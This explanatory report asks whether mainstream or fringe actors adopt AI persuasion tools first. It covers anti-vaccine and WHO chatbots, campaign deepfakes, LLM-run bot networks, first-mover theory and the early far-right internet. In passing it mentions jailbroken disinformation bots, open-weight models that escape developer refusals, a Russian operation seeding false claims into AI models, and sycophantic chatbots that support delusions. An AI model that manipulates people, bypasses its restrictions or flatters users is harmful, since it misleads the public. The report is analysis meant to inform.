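# Who adopts AI persuasion tools first: mainstream or fringe actors?

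## What are AI persuasion tools, and who counts as mainstream or fringe?

AI persuasion tools use artificial intelligence to produce, target or deliver messages meant to change what people believe, value or do. Election campaigns, governments, health agencies and conspiracy sites all use them. People disagree about which of these groups tends to adopt them first, and about whether being first is much of an advantage.

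Public health offers a small example. In December 2023 Mike Adams, who runs the anti-vaccine website Natural News, announced a free chatbot for people to download and run on their own computers. He promised to release it by the end of March 2024 and to build it on open-source models and millions of documents his team had collected, according to Respectful Insolence's *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023), a post by the surgeon David Gorski. On 2 April 2024 the World Health Organization unveiled its own chatbot, S.A.R.A.H., according to the WHO's news list. The chatbot talked with users in eight languages about stress, smoking and other everyday health habits. Just over two weeks later Nix (2024), in *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information*, reported that it was giving wrong medical answers. The WHO's *S.A.R.A.H* page now calls the project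 a research prototype, "not currently in active public deployment".

Adams announced first, by about four months, and WHO released a product within days of the deadline Adams had set. Adams's project produced a model, Neo-LLM, trained using more than 100,000 Natural News articles, but Futurism's *Anti-Vaxx Bots* could not establish how many people had downloaded it. In July 2025, Adams announced the launch of another chatbot, Enoch. The most important figure, how many people each side's chatbots persuaded, is missing for both.

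*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that contests of opinion may come to depend on who holds the best system. If they do, it could matter a good deal whether mainstream or fringe actors adopt these tools first.

### The kinds of tool

This report uses "persuasion" in a broad sense. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines it as influencing someone by appealing to their thinking or decision-making, in a way the person can in principle resist. This includes rational persuasion, which works openly through evidence and argument, and manipulation, which works covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. Deception also counts, as manipulation by means of false beliefs. A definition limited to honest argument would rule out covert propagandists as early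 adopters, no matter how soon they used AI tools.

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) uses an even broader definition, counting any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. By that definition, a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT persuades people even if no group has adopted it for that purpose. Such persuasion is real, but adoption requires someone with an audience and an aim.

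The simplest AI persuasion tools generate text and ads. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India for *Generative Propaganda*. One of them, an Indian influencer, said ChatGPT is useful for getting a hashtag to trend because it varies the captions enough to get past fact-checkers. A hired writer runs out of ways to word the same caption, and fact-checkers then notice the spam.

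Synthetic images and video get most of the press coverage. In January 2026 Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, ran a 40-second ad in which his Senate primary opponent, John Cornyn, dances with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reported that the ad was clearly fabricated and carried a disclosure in small print. Fakes like this don't have to fool anyone. Daepp and colleagues found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious on purpose, because a cartoonish picture delivers the message and carries less legal risk.

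A conversational persuader responds to what each person says. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters, inviting them to ask questions of a virtual assistant that favoured the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

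Automated accounts pose as members of the public. Jones and Bergen cite a network of 600 accounts, run by language models, that put more than 130,000 posts on X to try to sway the 2024 US presidential election. A person could manage the workload of one account, a little over 200 posts, but using language models avoids the need for 600 people.

Some AI persuasion tools simulate voters instead of addressing them. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican strategists using a platform called Aaru to build a pool of AI agents that represents the voters of an area, then polling the agents or showing them a draft ad. Under guidelines discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, using simulated voters to find out what real voters think is too risky, while testing a message on them is a separate matter. Daepp and colleagues left analytic software out of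 their study because its direct effect on public debate is limited. Such software is still a persuasion tool because it helps determine which messages real people get.

### Four meanings of "fringe"

In ordinary use, a mainstream actor is a group with wide public standing or institutional power, such as a government, a major party or a health agency. A fringe actor is a group outside accepted politics or expert opinion, usually with few resources. The word "fringe" combines being poor, being far from power, rejecting expert consensus and using methods that others consider illegitimate, but many actors have only one or two of these properties.

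| Actor | Few resources | Far from power | Rejects expert consensus | Methods others call illegitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | No | No | No | No |
| Long-shot candidate | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| Covert state operation | No | No | When it helps | Yes |
| US health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. | No | No | Its head does, on vaccines | No |
| Natural News | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Critics say so |

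A covert state operation counts as fringe because its methods fall outside accepted bounds, even if the state behind it has plenty of money. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and was promoting its own chatbot at the time, one Russian influence operation published 6.3 million articles in 2025, repeating 207 false claims until leading AI models picked them up.

Being fringe in the sense of using those methods removes a restraint on adoption, whereas being short of money, if it has any effect, adds one. Daepp and colleagues found that fear of prosecution and a ruined reputation held back Indian influencers and AI start-ups, whose clients know who they are. Anonymous troll groups and foreign content farms had much less to lose.

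A group's distance from power can also change. KSL reported that Zohran Mamdani used AI chatbots to organize volunteers and attract influencers while the political establishment opposed him. He is now mayor of New York. Classifying early adopters by their current standing would count his campaign as mainstream, so the classification has to use each group's standing when it adopted the tool.

A governing body is harder to classify when its leader disputes the experts. Kennedy, the US health secretary, founded the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense, as an article carried by UNMC, the University of Nebraska Medical Center, noted in 2025. Under Kennedy, the health department launched a nutrition website with an "Ask" box that sends visitors' questions to Grok, a general-purpose assistant, according to 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your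 Rectum*. This is clearly mainstream adoption if "mainstream" means having institutional power. It is much weaker evidence of adoption by the pro-science side, even though the site deals with food and not vaccines. Arguments that "the mainstream" will lead tend to switch between meaning the rich and meaning the scientifically orthodox, which are not the same group in this case.

Natural News is hard to classify as mainstream or fringe because its founder, Adams, rejects medical consensus but has professional experience in email marketing. By Gorski's account, he once ran a software company in that field that did tens of millions of dollars of business a year, and its products helped clients get past spam filters.

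### From first trial to effect

"Adopted first" can refer to a first trial, routine use, scale, or effect. A first trial is a group's first use of a tool on a real audience. Use is routine once the tool is part of the group's ordinary weekly work. Scale is the number of messages sent or people reached, and effect is whether those people then change what they believe or do.

First trials are cheap and often odd. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes how artists in Denmark founded the Synthetic Party in 2022 and had an AI model draw up its programme. *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2025) calls American campaigns' earliest uses "uninspiring": more email appeals, more data harvesting and the occasional stunt.

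In the spring of 2026, which American party was ahead in adopting AI depended on the measure. In a survey of political consultants cited by Axios, 64% of Republicans used AI daily in their work, compared with 49% of Democrats. But a Democratic-aligned group had just sent a chatbot to 1.1 million Wisconsin voters, while a Republican operative was still describing AI agents that would phone voters as a future development.

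The split is understandable because each stage requires different things. One enthusiast can run a trial. Routine use requires an organization that lets its staff use the tools. The Democratic National Committee, for example, had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Gemini. Operating at scale requires money or a supply of disposable accounts, and having an effect requires an audience willing to listen.

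People mistake scale for effect more often than any other stage. In Wisconsin, fewer than 1% of the voters who got a text replied. Taylor won easily, but we can learn very little from a lopsided race about what the chatbot contributed. Experiments suggest a similar gap between use and effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. How often a model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

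### First-mover advantage and the offense-defense balance

*First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) defines first-mover advantage, a term from business research, as the benefit a firm enjoys because it entered a new market early. For persuasion, a stricter definition is more useful because it excludes temporary head starts. Under this definition, the benefit must come from using a tool before rivals do and must last after they have it too.

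Lieberman and Montgomery are wary of first-mover advantage, an idea they helped to popularize. They ask whether the pioneer was first to invent the technology, sell a product or build a market, and they distrust any claim of advantage without a mechanism. They name four mechanisms: technology the pioneer can keep to itself, scarce resources it can acquire before others, the expense or effort customers face in switching away, and network effects, where a product gains value as more people use it. A campaign that rents the same commercial model as its opponent has no technology to keep to itself. It might still hold a place in the audience's mind, which Lieberman and Montgomery consider a scarce resource and potentially the most important one.

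Followers have advantages too, since they can copy what worked and skip what failed. Older research that Lieberman and Montgomery cited found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost. It is also hard to tell how much moving early helps, because firms that move early are often more capable and might have done well whenever they moved. Likewise, a rich party that adopts AI early and then wins might have won anyway.

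The offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) describe it as the relative ease of attacking and defending, given a particular objective and set of actors. One measure they use is D/A, where D is the defender's spending and A is the least an attacker must spend to reach a chosen level of success. A higher D/A means an easier attack. Suppose a health agency spends $3 million answering vaccine rumours. If an attacker must then spend at least $1 million to persuade a tenth of parents of a rumour, D/A is 3; if the minimum is $6 million, D/A is 0.5. Applied to persuasion, the balance is about whether a technology helps those who spread false or manipulative messages more than those who resist and correct them.

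Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish this balance from the advantage of striking first. The distinction matters because a health agency could adopt a tool a year before its opponents and still lose ground once they had it, if they got more from each dollar than the agency did. Mainstream actors can also use these tools for offense. Mike Collins, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake in which the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff mocks farmers in words that Ossoff never spoke.

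### What would count as evidence

The mainstream-first assumption is that well-resourced or pro-science actors will adopt AI persuasion before their opponents and gain a lead from it. Burtell and Woodside observed that money, AI expertise and data could all favor such actors, but that a ban on commercial use might leave the power with states or criminals instead. Evidence that mainstream actors adopt first would not show that they gain a lead, or vice versa.

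Testing the claim that mainstream actors adopt first requires dated evidence showing whether established groups or their opponents were first to use the same kind of tool routinely in the same contest. Announcements count for little. The claim that mainstream actors gain from adopting early requires a measured change in what an audience believes or does, and that change must last after opponents catch up. Evidence that fringe groups reached scale first would count against the first claim. A mainstream lead that brought only a temporary advantage would be consistent with the first claim but would refute the second. S.A.R.A.H. is weak evidence that a health agency can adopt early, and no evidence that it gained by doing so.

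The historical record is systematically incomplete. Lieberman and Montgomery point out that business data often go back only as far as the first firm that succeeded, so pioneers that failed are left out. Early persuasion tools that failed are easy to miss for the same reason. Covert users hide on purpose, and even open campaigns can mislead. According to Schneier on Security, the Trump campaign publicly disparaged data-driven campaigning in 2016 while relying heavily on digital advertising and voters' social media data, and outsiders learned of this only afterwards. According to the same essay, the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not come to light until 2027 or later. A list of known early adopters will therefore overrepresent groups like WHO, which publish what they are doing, relative to groups that prefer not to.

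## Why might mainstream and pro-science groups be expected to adopt first?

In 2023 many people feared that someone would build chatbots to spread disinformation about COVID vaccines. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that the opponents of disinformation would probably use the technology first, because they had ten times as many people and a hundred times as much support from the organizations that mattered. He considered vaccine disinformation about as unpopular as a cause can be, and governments, social media companies and AI companies were eager to censor it. Anyone could already get a chatbot that repeated conventional liberal opinions, but he knew of none that was much good at disinformation. He expected the establishment's bots to reach "version 10.0" before anyone released the first jailbroken disinformation bot, one whose users had bypassed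 its developer's restrictions.

Most of the post explains why Alexander doubted that propaganda bots would matter much. The case that worried him most was a bot that befriends people online for months and occasionally slips in a claim about vaccines. He thought people would screen out strangers, platforms would demand payment or proof of humanity, and anyone who found out an online friend was a bot promoting Pepsi would never buy Pepsi again. He therefore claims only that if anybody uses these bots, the establishment will probably use them first.

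He also allowed that perhaps only people who spread disinformation would be unscrupulous enough to pose as your friend, though he doubted it because he kept getting fundraising texts after a single small donation to Democrats. This exception could be important. A health agency risks little by running a chatbot under its own name but a great deal by running a thousand accounts that pose as people's friends, so the two tools might well have different first users.

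One of Alexander's reasons for calm no longer holds. He expected chatbots to be much worse "for many years" than Alex Berenson, a prolific writer against COVID vaccines. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, in which AI systems persuaded better than expert humans. The humans matched the AI only when the researchers artificially constrained it. Alexander's other reason still holds. Berenson alone already writes more than most people will ever read, so his influence is limited by how many people come across his arguments. The experiments didn't test that limit, because their participants were recruited in advance.

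### The climate bots

Alexander later added figures from a commenter, who wrote that 83.1% of bot tweets about climate change supported activism and 16.9% supported skepticism. The commenter also quoted the study's abstract, which recommended "making use of benign social bots for science popularization".

These figures fit Alexander's argument but are weak evidence for it. They don't show which side used bots first or who ran them, and individual climate activists running bots would hardly count as the establishment. The figures also need to be compared with what human users posted. If humans supported activism by an even wider margin than bots did, then skeptics relied more on bots.

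A different study suggests that this is possible. Thomas Marlow and his co-authors studied tweets about climate change from the weeks around Donald Trump's 2017 announcement that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Suspected bots wrote roughly a quarter of them, according to Scientific American's *Twitter Bots Are a Major Source of Climate Disinformation*. Marlow's team found that suspected bots were more common in some topics, including attacks on climate research.

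The two findings are compatible. Suppose 900 tweets support climate activism, 100 are skeptical, and bots wrote 250 of the 1,000. If the bot tweets split as in Alexander's figures, about 208 support activism and 42 are skeptical. Bots would then have written 23% of the activist tweets and 42% of the skeptical ones, so the fringe side depends on bots more even though the mainstream side has more of them. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so they measured much cruder automation than the chatbots Alexander had in mind.

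### Williams's broader version

In 2024 the philosopher Dan Williams gave four reasons for thinking that people exaggerate the threat of AI disinformation to Western democracies. One was that the establishment would have more powerful AI than its opponents. By "establishment" he meant governments, international organizations, mainstream media and corporations that answer to governments. He argued that access to the best technology is part of what makes them the establishment. He pointed out that it was easy to get GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to argue for vaccines but very hard to get it to argue against them. In his view, the establishment could do anything with AI that anti-establishment propagandists could, and do it better. It would also have better tools for detecting and countering their propaganda.

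Williams quoted Alexander's post in support, so the two essays are not independent. They also make different claims. Alexander described a race in which the side that gets there first wins. Williams compared the two sides' power, and his argument would hold even if the establishment started late.

One reader replied that the establishment's AI would probably be only slightly better, and questioned why even a large advantage would help. Propaganda may not cancel out other propaganda, because people mostly see messages that fit what they already believe. For example, a health agency's chatbot might be twice as persuasive as an anti-vaccine group's. If the group's followers never open the agency's chatbot, they hear only the weaker one, which still persuades them. Both audiences end up more certain than before. Williams answered that he had never said a win for establishment propaganda would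 be good. He objected to people assuming that AI will help only the other side.

Another reader, who mostly disagreed with the alarm about AI, suggested that disinformation is meant to destroy trust in anonymous conversation online, not to change minds. This suggestion is a serious problem for Williams's argument. A propagandist who wants people to distrust everything can manage with a mediocre model and a lot of accounts. The establishment can't counter this by running better bots, since more bots would add to the distrust.

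### The argument in four premises

Neither writer sets out every step between having more resources and having a lasting advantage. The full argument needs something like these premises:

1. **Strength:** Mainstream actors have more money, supporters and data, which bring them better persuasion tools.
2. **Mostly strength:** AI developers' restrictions favor the establishment, because they obstruct messages that contradict official or expert opinion. They also affect timing if opponents need a while to get around them.
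3. **Timing:** Groups with better tools start using them earlier.
4. **From timing to strength:** Earlier use brings influence that lasts after opponents have similar tools.

Money can buy better tools. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI researcher Beth Barnes imagined a developer paying people $20 an hour to chat with an AI and then report their opinions. At that price, $100 million buys five million hours, or 30 million ten-minute conversations to train on. Few fringe groups could afford anything close to that. Philosophy Bear, the blogger Alexander was answering, made an older form of the argument from the political left, fearing that the wealthy would control vast numbers of bots because the chips that run them are expensive.

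But Barnes also described how AI might reduce the establishment's advantage. American universities, newsrooms and technology companies employ people who are more left-leaning and cosmopolitan than the average American, which leaves populist movements short of talented writers. AI could do some of that writing. Barnes also pointed out that training a model to persuade is cheaper than training it to explain things correctly. A developer can test persuasiveness by asking people whether the model persuaded them, but needs experts to check its explanations. A pro-science group that insists on accuracy has to pay for those experts, an expense that a rich group unconcerned with accuracy can avoid.

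Unlike money, which favors the rich, developers' restrictions on writing anti-vaccine arguments favor people who agree with the medical consensus. An official who rejects that consensus, as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. does on vaccines, would get the same refusal as any other user. But a company's rules for its own chatbot don't bind someone who downloads an open-weight model. In the same year that Alexander wrote his post, Mike Adams of Natural News announced a chatbot that he planned to build on open-source models.

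The weakest premise is that better tools come into use earlier. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued nearly the opposite in *The Battle for Power on the Internet* (2013), saying that dissidents, criminals and other marginal groups adopt new technology quickly because bureaucracy doesn't slow them down, and sometimes law and ethics don't either. Institutions are slower, but they have more power for the technology to magnify. Syrian dissidents used Facebook to organize, and the Syrian government used it to identify dissidents to arrest. By Schneier's estimate, police took a decade to catch up with online criminals. His examples involve organizing and crime more than persuasion, but they show that a group with far more resources can still start later.

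In a 2020 essay, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo expected larger ideologies to have more money and data for building persuasion tools, and the tools to improve with use. A large movement would persuade more people, learn from those conversations and persuade better the next time, which would lead to fewer and more powerful ideologies. This feedback loop is the most plausible mechanism in these essays for a lasting first-mover advantage, because a rival can rent the same model but can't easily get the same records of what worked.

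The same essay describes how a reckless actor could go first. People may hold back from building a persuasion tool because it seems unethical or dangerous. As the cost and risk fall, whoever minds the risk least eventually tries it, which could set off "a cascade of more and richer people building better and better versions". In this scenario, wealthier imitators soon overtake the first user. Kokotajlo also noted that a community can use its own chat logs and emails to strengthen its members' loyalty. Even a small movement may have detailed records like these, which could help it keep its followers when a richer opponent tries to win them over.

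Williams's own essay gives reasons to doubt that any influence would last. He argued that political persuasion is extremely hard because people distrust unfamiliar sources, choose what they read and often drop a new belief quickly. For example, if a friend shares a story that the Pope has endorsed Trump, you may believe it until you notice that the BBC hasn't confirmed it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) likewise expects lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult at scale, even if AI is widely used. If that is right, adopting first would help neither side much, and the establishment's advantage would be less frightening than Williams and Alexander suggested, at least where it depends on changing minds rather than silencing people.

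Kokotajlo thought that modest effects could be enough for ideologies with the latest tools to gain ground on those without them. In a comment on Barnes's essay, he imagined that every weekly hour of ideological media moves a person two percentile points along the political spectrum, and that AI doubles the effect. Someone who watches five hours a week would move 20 points instead of 10. He also imagined one censor with AI assistants doing work that used to take hundreds or thousands of people. He offered the numbers as an illustration and called for research to measure the real ones.

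### Would an establishment lead be good?

Alexander and Williams both saw an establishment lead as a danger. Alexander thought the biggest threat from propaganda bots might be "a force multiplier for locking in establishment narratives and drowning out dissent", and Williams called this an important worry. Alexander pointed readers who weren't worried about this in the United States to China, where the government already hires people to post propaganda. Neither writer assumed that officials would behave well. The Trump administration has since circulated at least 14 AI-generated images in a year, according to Psychiatric Times (2026).

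An official narrative can be wrong, and it is harder to correct if nobody hears the people who object. American television had a version of this problem when three networks dominated the news. Dylan Matthews writes in *Pro-social media* (2026) that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. A few years later, Smith could have said the same things without trouble.

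Matthews nevertheless gives AI "one cheer" for bringing people's views of reality closer together. Chatbots answer most people in much the same way, whereas social media shows each person a different feed. Even Grok, built by Elon Musk's company, has contradicted conservatives on X who asked it to settle an argument. Matthews is less sure about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, which has led some chatbots to support delusions.

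Williams has become more hopeful too. His March 2026 essay argues that chatbots move influence back toward experts, and Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising" to it. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone, and that highly partisan or false answers would hinder this. Hvylya reports that he compared chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed for assembling facts for the public.

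This argument differs from the one Williams made in 2024 because a general-purpose assistant can give people the standard medical advice without a health agency adopting anything. Pro-science groups could therefore gain from AI even if their opponents were first to use it as a persuasion tool, though they would be relying on companies they don't control. Roper objects that chatbots replace the owners of newspapers with the owners of AI models, who have even less interest in challenging the powerful. He notes that Google has begun testing AI-rewritten headlines on news stories without the publishers' permission.

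### Barnes on defenses

For Barnes, the most important question of timing is whether people get truth-tracking assistants before they encounter powerful persuasion. These assistants are AI systems that reliably follow the evidence and filter out manipulative content, so they can protect people who already use and trust them when powerful persuaders arrive. If the persuaders come first, there is probably a "point of no return", after which whoever controls the persuaders can take over any attempt to certify AI as truthful.

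Barnes's test for highly competent persuasion shows why being late could be so harmful. People are warned that an AI may be lying to them, then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if about half of them trust it above their other sources for the next few days. Someone who trusted it that much could easily ask it which truthful assistant to install. Barnes gave a 15% chance that such a system would become feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and called her estimates "very made-up".

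The public would benefit from adopting good filters early, whoever makes them, and a health agency's own persuasive chatbot is no substitute. But somebody has to decide what counts as truthful. In one of Barnes's scenarios, technology companies keep optimizing their replies to disinformation until the replies are close to propaganda for whatever experts and authorities believe. In another, Western governments require AI assistants to tell people which sources to trust.

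## Which online tools did fringe movements adopt early?

American white supremacists were running dial-up bulletin boards in 1984, when few households had a computer. This is the best-known evidence for Schneier's view that marginal groups adopt new technology quickly. Later cases support his view less well, because mainstream organizations usually started using the web and Twitter first.

The groups in this section count as fringe because of their views. Most were also short of money, but the Islamic State, which governed territory and collected taxes, was not.

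| Tool | Fringe use | Mainstream use | Who was earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin boards | Neo-Nazi boards, 1984 | No agreed date for a party or government agency | Possibly fringe |
| Websites, United States | Stormfront, May 1995 | White House, October 1994 | Mainstream |
| Websites, Britain | Far-right sites, by 1998 to 2000 | Main parties, by the 1997 election | Probably mainstream |
| Facebook, on vaccines | 317 anti-vaccine pages in 2019 | 24% of US local health departments by about 2012 | Unsettled |
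| Twitter | At least 46,000 accounts backing the Islamic State, late 2014 | White House, May 2009 | Mainstream |

### Bulletin boards

A bulletin board system was a personal computer that people could dial into from another computer, over a phone line, to read posts, leave messages and copy files. Two Chicago hobbyists opened the first public one in 1978. The following year, a company launched The Source, an online service for home-computer owners, according to *A Net Before the Web, Part 1*.

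American neo-Nazis wanted computers early but struggled to pay for them. In *Far-right extremists have been organizing online since before the internet*, Kahn quotes a 1981 appeal in which Matt Koehl, the head of a neo-Nazi party, asked for donations to "Help the Party Enter The Computer Age". Another neo-Nazi, Harold Covington, begged for a printer, a scanner and a "serious PC", and complained that the movement's enemies already had the technology.

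Louis Beam, a former Texas Klan leader, wanted the movement to work through small cells, so that police who infiltrated one would learn nothing about the others. He saw computers as a way for the cells to communicate. In 1982 he drove a Commodore 64, an early home computer, 800 kilometres to an armed commune in Arkansas, according to a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald. Kerry Noble, the second-in-command there, told him, "This is never going to fly." The commune's members were loggers, mechanics and construction workers, and Noble couldn't imagine them typing instructions to a machine.

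Beam opened the Aryan Nations Liberty Net in 1984, naming it after the white supremacist group he had joined in Idaho. It took him a year to get it running, and it was slow and showed only text, according to Hoffman and Ware's *Online Extremism Is Decades in the Making* (2024). His total spending is unknown, but as a guide, an Apple IIe starter system cost $1,260 in 1983, or about $3,315 in 2024 dollars. Callers needed a computer and a modem, which was still hard to get, and many would have paid long-distance charges.

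Beam announced his board, Liberty Net, in the printed *Inter-Klan Newsletter & Survival Alert*, with log-on instructions and advice on what to buy. Callers could read propaganda and find like-minded groups in other states. The board also raised money, and Beam hoped it would attract young computer hackers. He reserved one part, which required a special code, for Klan and Aryan Nations officers and a few people he selected. *Online Hate* (Winter, 2019) mentions a flyer that circulated in Canada in August 1984, offering access through Liberty Net to material that Canadian law banned.

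Kahn calls Beam's Liberty Net the first far-right board, but Winter cites a claim that George Dietz, publisher of the neo-Nazi magazine *Liberty Bell*, opened one slightly earlier in 1984. Dietz ran it on an Apple computer and filled it with articles from the magazine. Callers chose a theme from a menu and got a collection of articles, according to research by Ian Glazman-Schillinger summarized in *The 1980s Prehistory of White Supremacist Websites* (Bruns, 2024). Users soon asked for and received pseudonyms.

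In 1985 Tom Metzger, the leader of White Aryan Resistance, opened a third board using a Commodore 64 and a 300-bit-per-second modem. At that speed, a 3,400-word essay would have taken roughly eleven minutes to arrive. Metzger's network still became more popular than Beam's or Dietz's.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish organization that monitors antisemitism, published *Computerized Networks of Hate* in 1985. Later writers have quoted it to support opposite conclusions. Hoffman and Ware cite the ADL's warnings that the networks were aimed at young people and that some far-right groups were talking more seriously about terrorism. The New York Times article quotes the ADL's judgment that there was "little to suggest that this represents a great leap forward" in spreading racist propaganda.

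In *The Web of Hate*, ADL analyst David Hoffman (1996) called the 1985 report "disturbingly prescient" about the technology but wrote that the early effort "floundered". Equipment and phone calls cost too much, the software was primitive, and few people had the skills to keep a system running. By his account, a local bulletin board generally got a handful of calls a day. Even ten a day would come to only 3,650 a year, many from the same people.

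Winter argues that the American far right did not take up the internet quickly, effectively or widely. Aryan Nations, for example, continued to rely mainly on its magazine, its newsletters and an annual congress. But Mike German, who spent 16 years at the FBI, recalled that he first heard the word "email" from neo-Nazi skinheads. Both accounts could be accurate, since a few enthusiasts could have been ahead of the FBI while most of their movement still relied on print.

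Liberty Net had little chance of reaching undecided people because of how users found it. Someone who got the phone number from a Klan newsletter was probably sympathetic already. The board could make such people more committed and put them in touch with each other, which was most of what Beam wanted.

### Stormfront and the White House

Accounts differ on whether Don Black, another former Klan leader, launched the Stormfront website in 1995 or 1996, but the earlier date is better supported. David Hoffman dated the site to May 1995 in a description of the web in the winter of 1995–96, when Stormfront already had a large archive and imitators. Stormfront had been a bulletin board before it was a website, which may have added to the confusion. Black had learned to use computers in federal prison, while serving three years for plotting to overthrow the government of Dominica.

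The White House had a website about seven months before he did. Vice President Al Gore unveiled it on 20 October 1994, according to the White House's *Vice President Unveils First Interactive Citizens' Handbook* (1994). Senator Dianne Feinstein of California also had a website for her 1994 re-election campaign. The claim that fringe groups were the first adopters therefore doesn't extend from bulletin boards to the web.

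Far-right groups were already using other parts of the internet, though. In February 1995, The Spokesman-Review named the Klan, White Aryan Resistance and affiliates of Aryan Nations among the groups going online. That April, Mike Whine, who worked for a British Jewish organization, told a conference that German neo-Nazis were exchanging messages online to avoid state surveillance, according to Times Higher Education's *Fascists march on to the Internet* (1995). The White House had been taking email from the public since June 1993, so these reports don't show that fringe groups were first.

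The White House site also reached far more people than Stormfront. The White House (1995) reported nearly 4 million requests for its main page in the first year, or about 11,000 a day, at a time when fewer than 10% of Americans had internet access. In August 1999, after the web had grown enormously, Stormfront was getting just over 2,000 visits a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Concern Widens Over Internet Spread of Hate Speech*. Requests and visits aren't quite the same measure, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

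Black's use of the site was more original. Most far-right groups used the web as they had used paper, posting texts for people to read, but Stormfront had a message board where users could answer one another. Running a website was also cheap. Black paid his provider about $200 a month, and other extremists paid much less. David Hoffman thought the web also attracted these groups because opponents constantly ridiculed them on Usenet, a collection of public discussion groups, while nobody could interrupt them on their own sites.

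Stormfront's membership grew from about 5,000 in 1999 to 11,000 in 2003 and more than 133,000 in 2008, though only about 20,000 of the 2008 members were active posters. It is less clear whether the site persuaded people or attracted people who already agreed with it. Chip Berlet, who studies the far right, addressed this in *Media Attention to Extremist Groups Online Gleans Supporters*, an article from the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks American hate groups. He said the internet had not brought established hate groups many card-carrying members, but had helped more young white men who were alienated focus their anger on Jews or Black people.

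### British fascists on the early web

The historian Paul Jackson writes in *Pioneers of World Wide Web Fascism* that British fascist groups around the year 2000 were "often amateurish and poorly resourced" but also "often eager early adopters". In 1999, shortly before he became leader of the British National Party (BNP), Nick Griffin wrote that the Nazis had seized on radio and loudspeakers, and that his party should do the same with the internet. He expected it to end the mass media's role as gatekeepers within ten years. By March 2001 the BNP's site had about 125 essays, reviews and interviews, along with videos to download. The site accepted donations by credit card, but new members still had to print and post a form.

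The launch dates of early fringe websites are hard to establish. Jackson worked from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Its first copy of the Holocaust denier David Irving's site dates from December 1998. The first copies of the National Front's and the BNP's sites date from November 1999 and August 2000. A site must be at least as old as its first copy but can be much older. The conspiracy theorist Simon Sheppard said his site had been running since June 1998, fourteen months before the archive's first working copy.

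The main British parties all had websites by the 1997 general election, so these groups may still have been behind them even if they went online a year or two earlier than the archive shows. Jackson's "early" is best understood as early in the history of the web, and perhaps early for such small organizations. The BNP may have been ahead in quality. Jackson cites the writer Jamie Bartlett's view that its site in the 2000s was sophisticated compared with those of other parties.

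The National Front had similar views and apparently similar enthusiasm, but less money. Its 1999 site had a homepage and seven other pages. The contact page listed nineteen postal addresses and one email address. The party said its email newsletter had just over 1,000 subscribers. Money therefore seems to have mattered even among groups keen to be online. A discussion group attached to the journal *Terra Firma*, which promoted a mixture of nationalism and anarchism, had an even smaller audience, with 108 members in February 2004.

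### Vaccines on the web and Facebook

Opponents of vaccination were prominent on the web by 2002. That year Davies, Chapman and Leask reported searching for "vaccination" and "immunisation" on seven leading search engines and looking at the first ten results from each; 43% of the sites opposed vaccination. Health agencies' late arrival does not fully explain this, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been on the web since 1995.

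The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues found something similar on Facebook. In a 2020 paper in *Nature*, they mapped pages involved in the vaccine debate during 2019, treating each page and its followers as a cluster and linking two clusters when one page recommended the other. They counted:

- 317 anti-vaccine clusters, with 4.2 million people
- 124 pro-vaccine clusters, with 6.9 million people
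- 885 undecided clusters, with 74.1 million people

The anti-vaccine side had fewer followers but more than twice as many pages. Its average page had about 13,000 followers, compared with about 56,000 on the pro-vaccine side. Anti-vaccine pages also had many links to undecided pages, such as parents' groups, in the main part of the network, an advantage that follower counts did not show. Pro-vaccine pages were mostly at the edges and linked largely to each other.

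Johnson's team built a mathematical model that reproduced the recent growth of anti-vaccine clusters and predicted that anti-vaccine views would dominate the network in about a decade. The forecast assumed that pages would keep forming links as they had before, but Facebook began removing anti-vaccine pages and groups during the pandemic. The forecast also covers only pages and their followers, and people who follow an anti-vaccine page may still get vaccinated.

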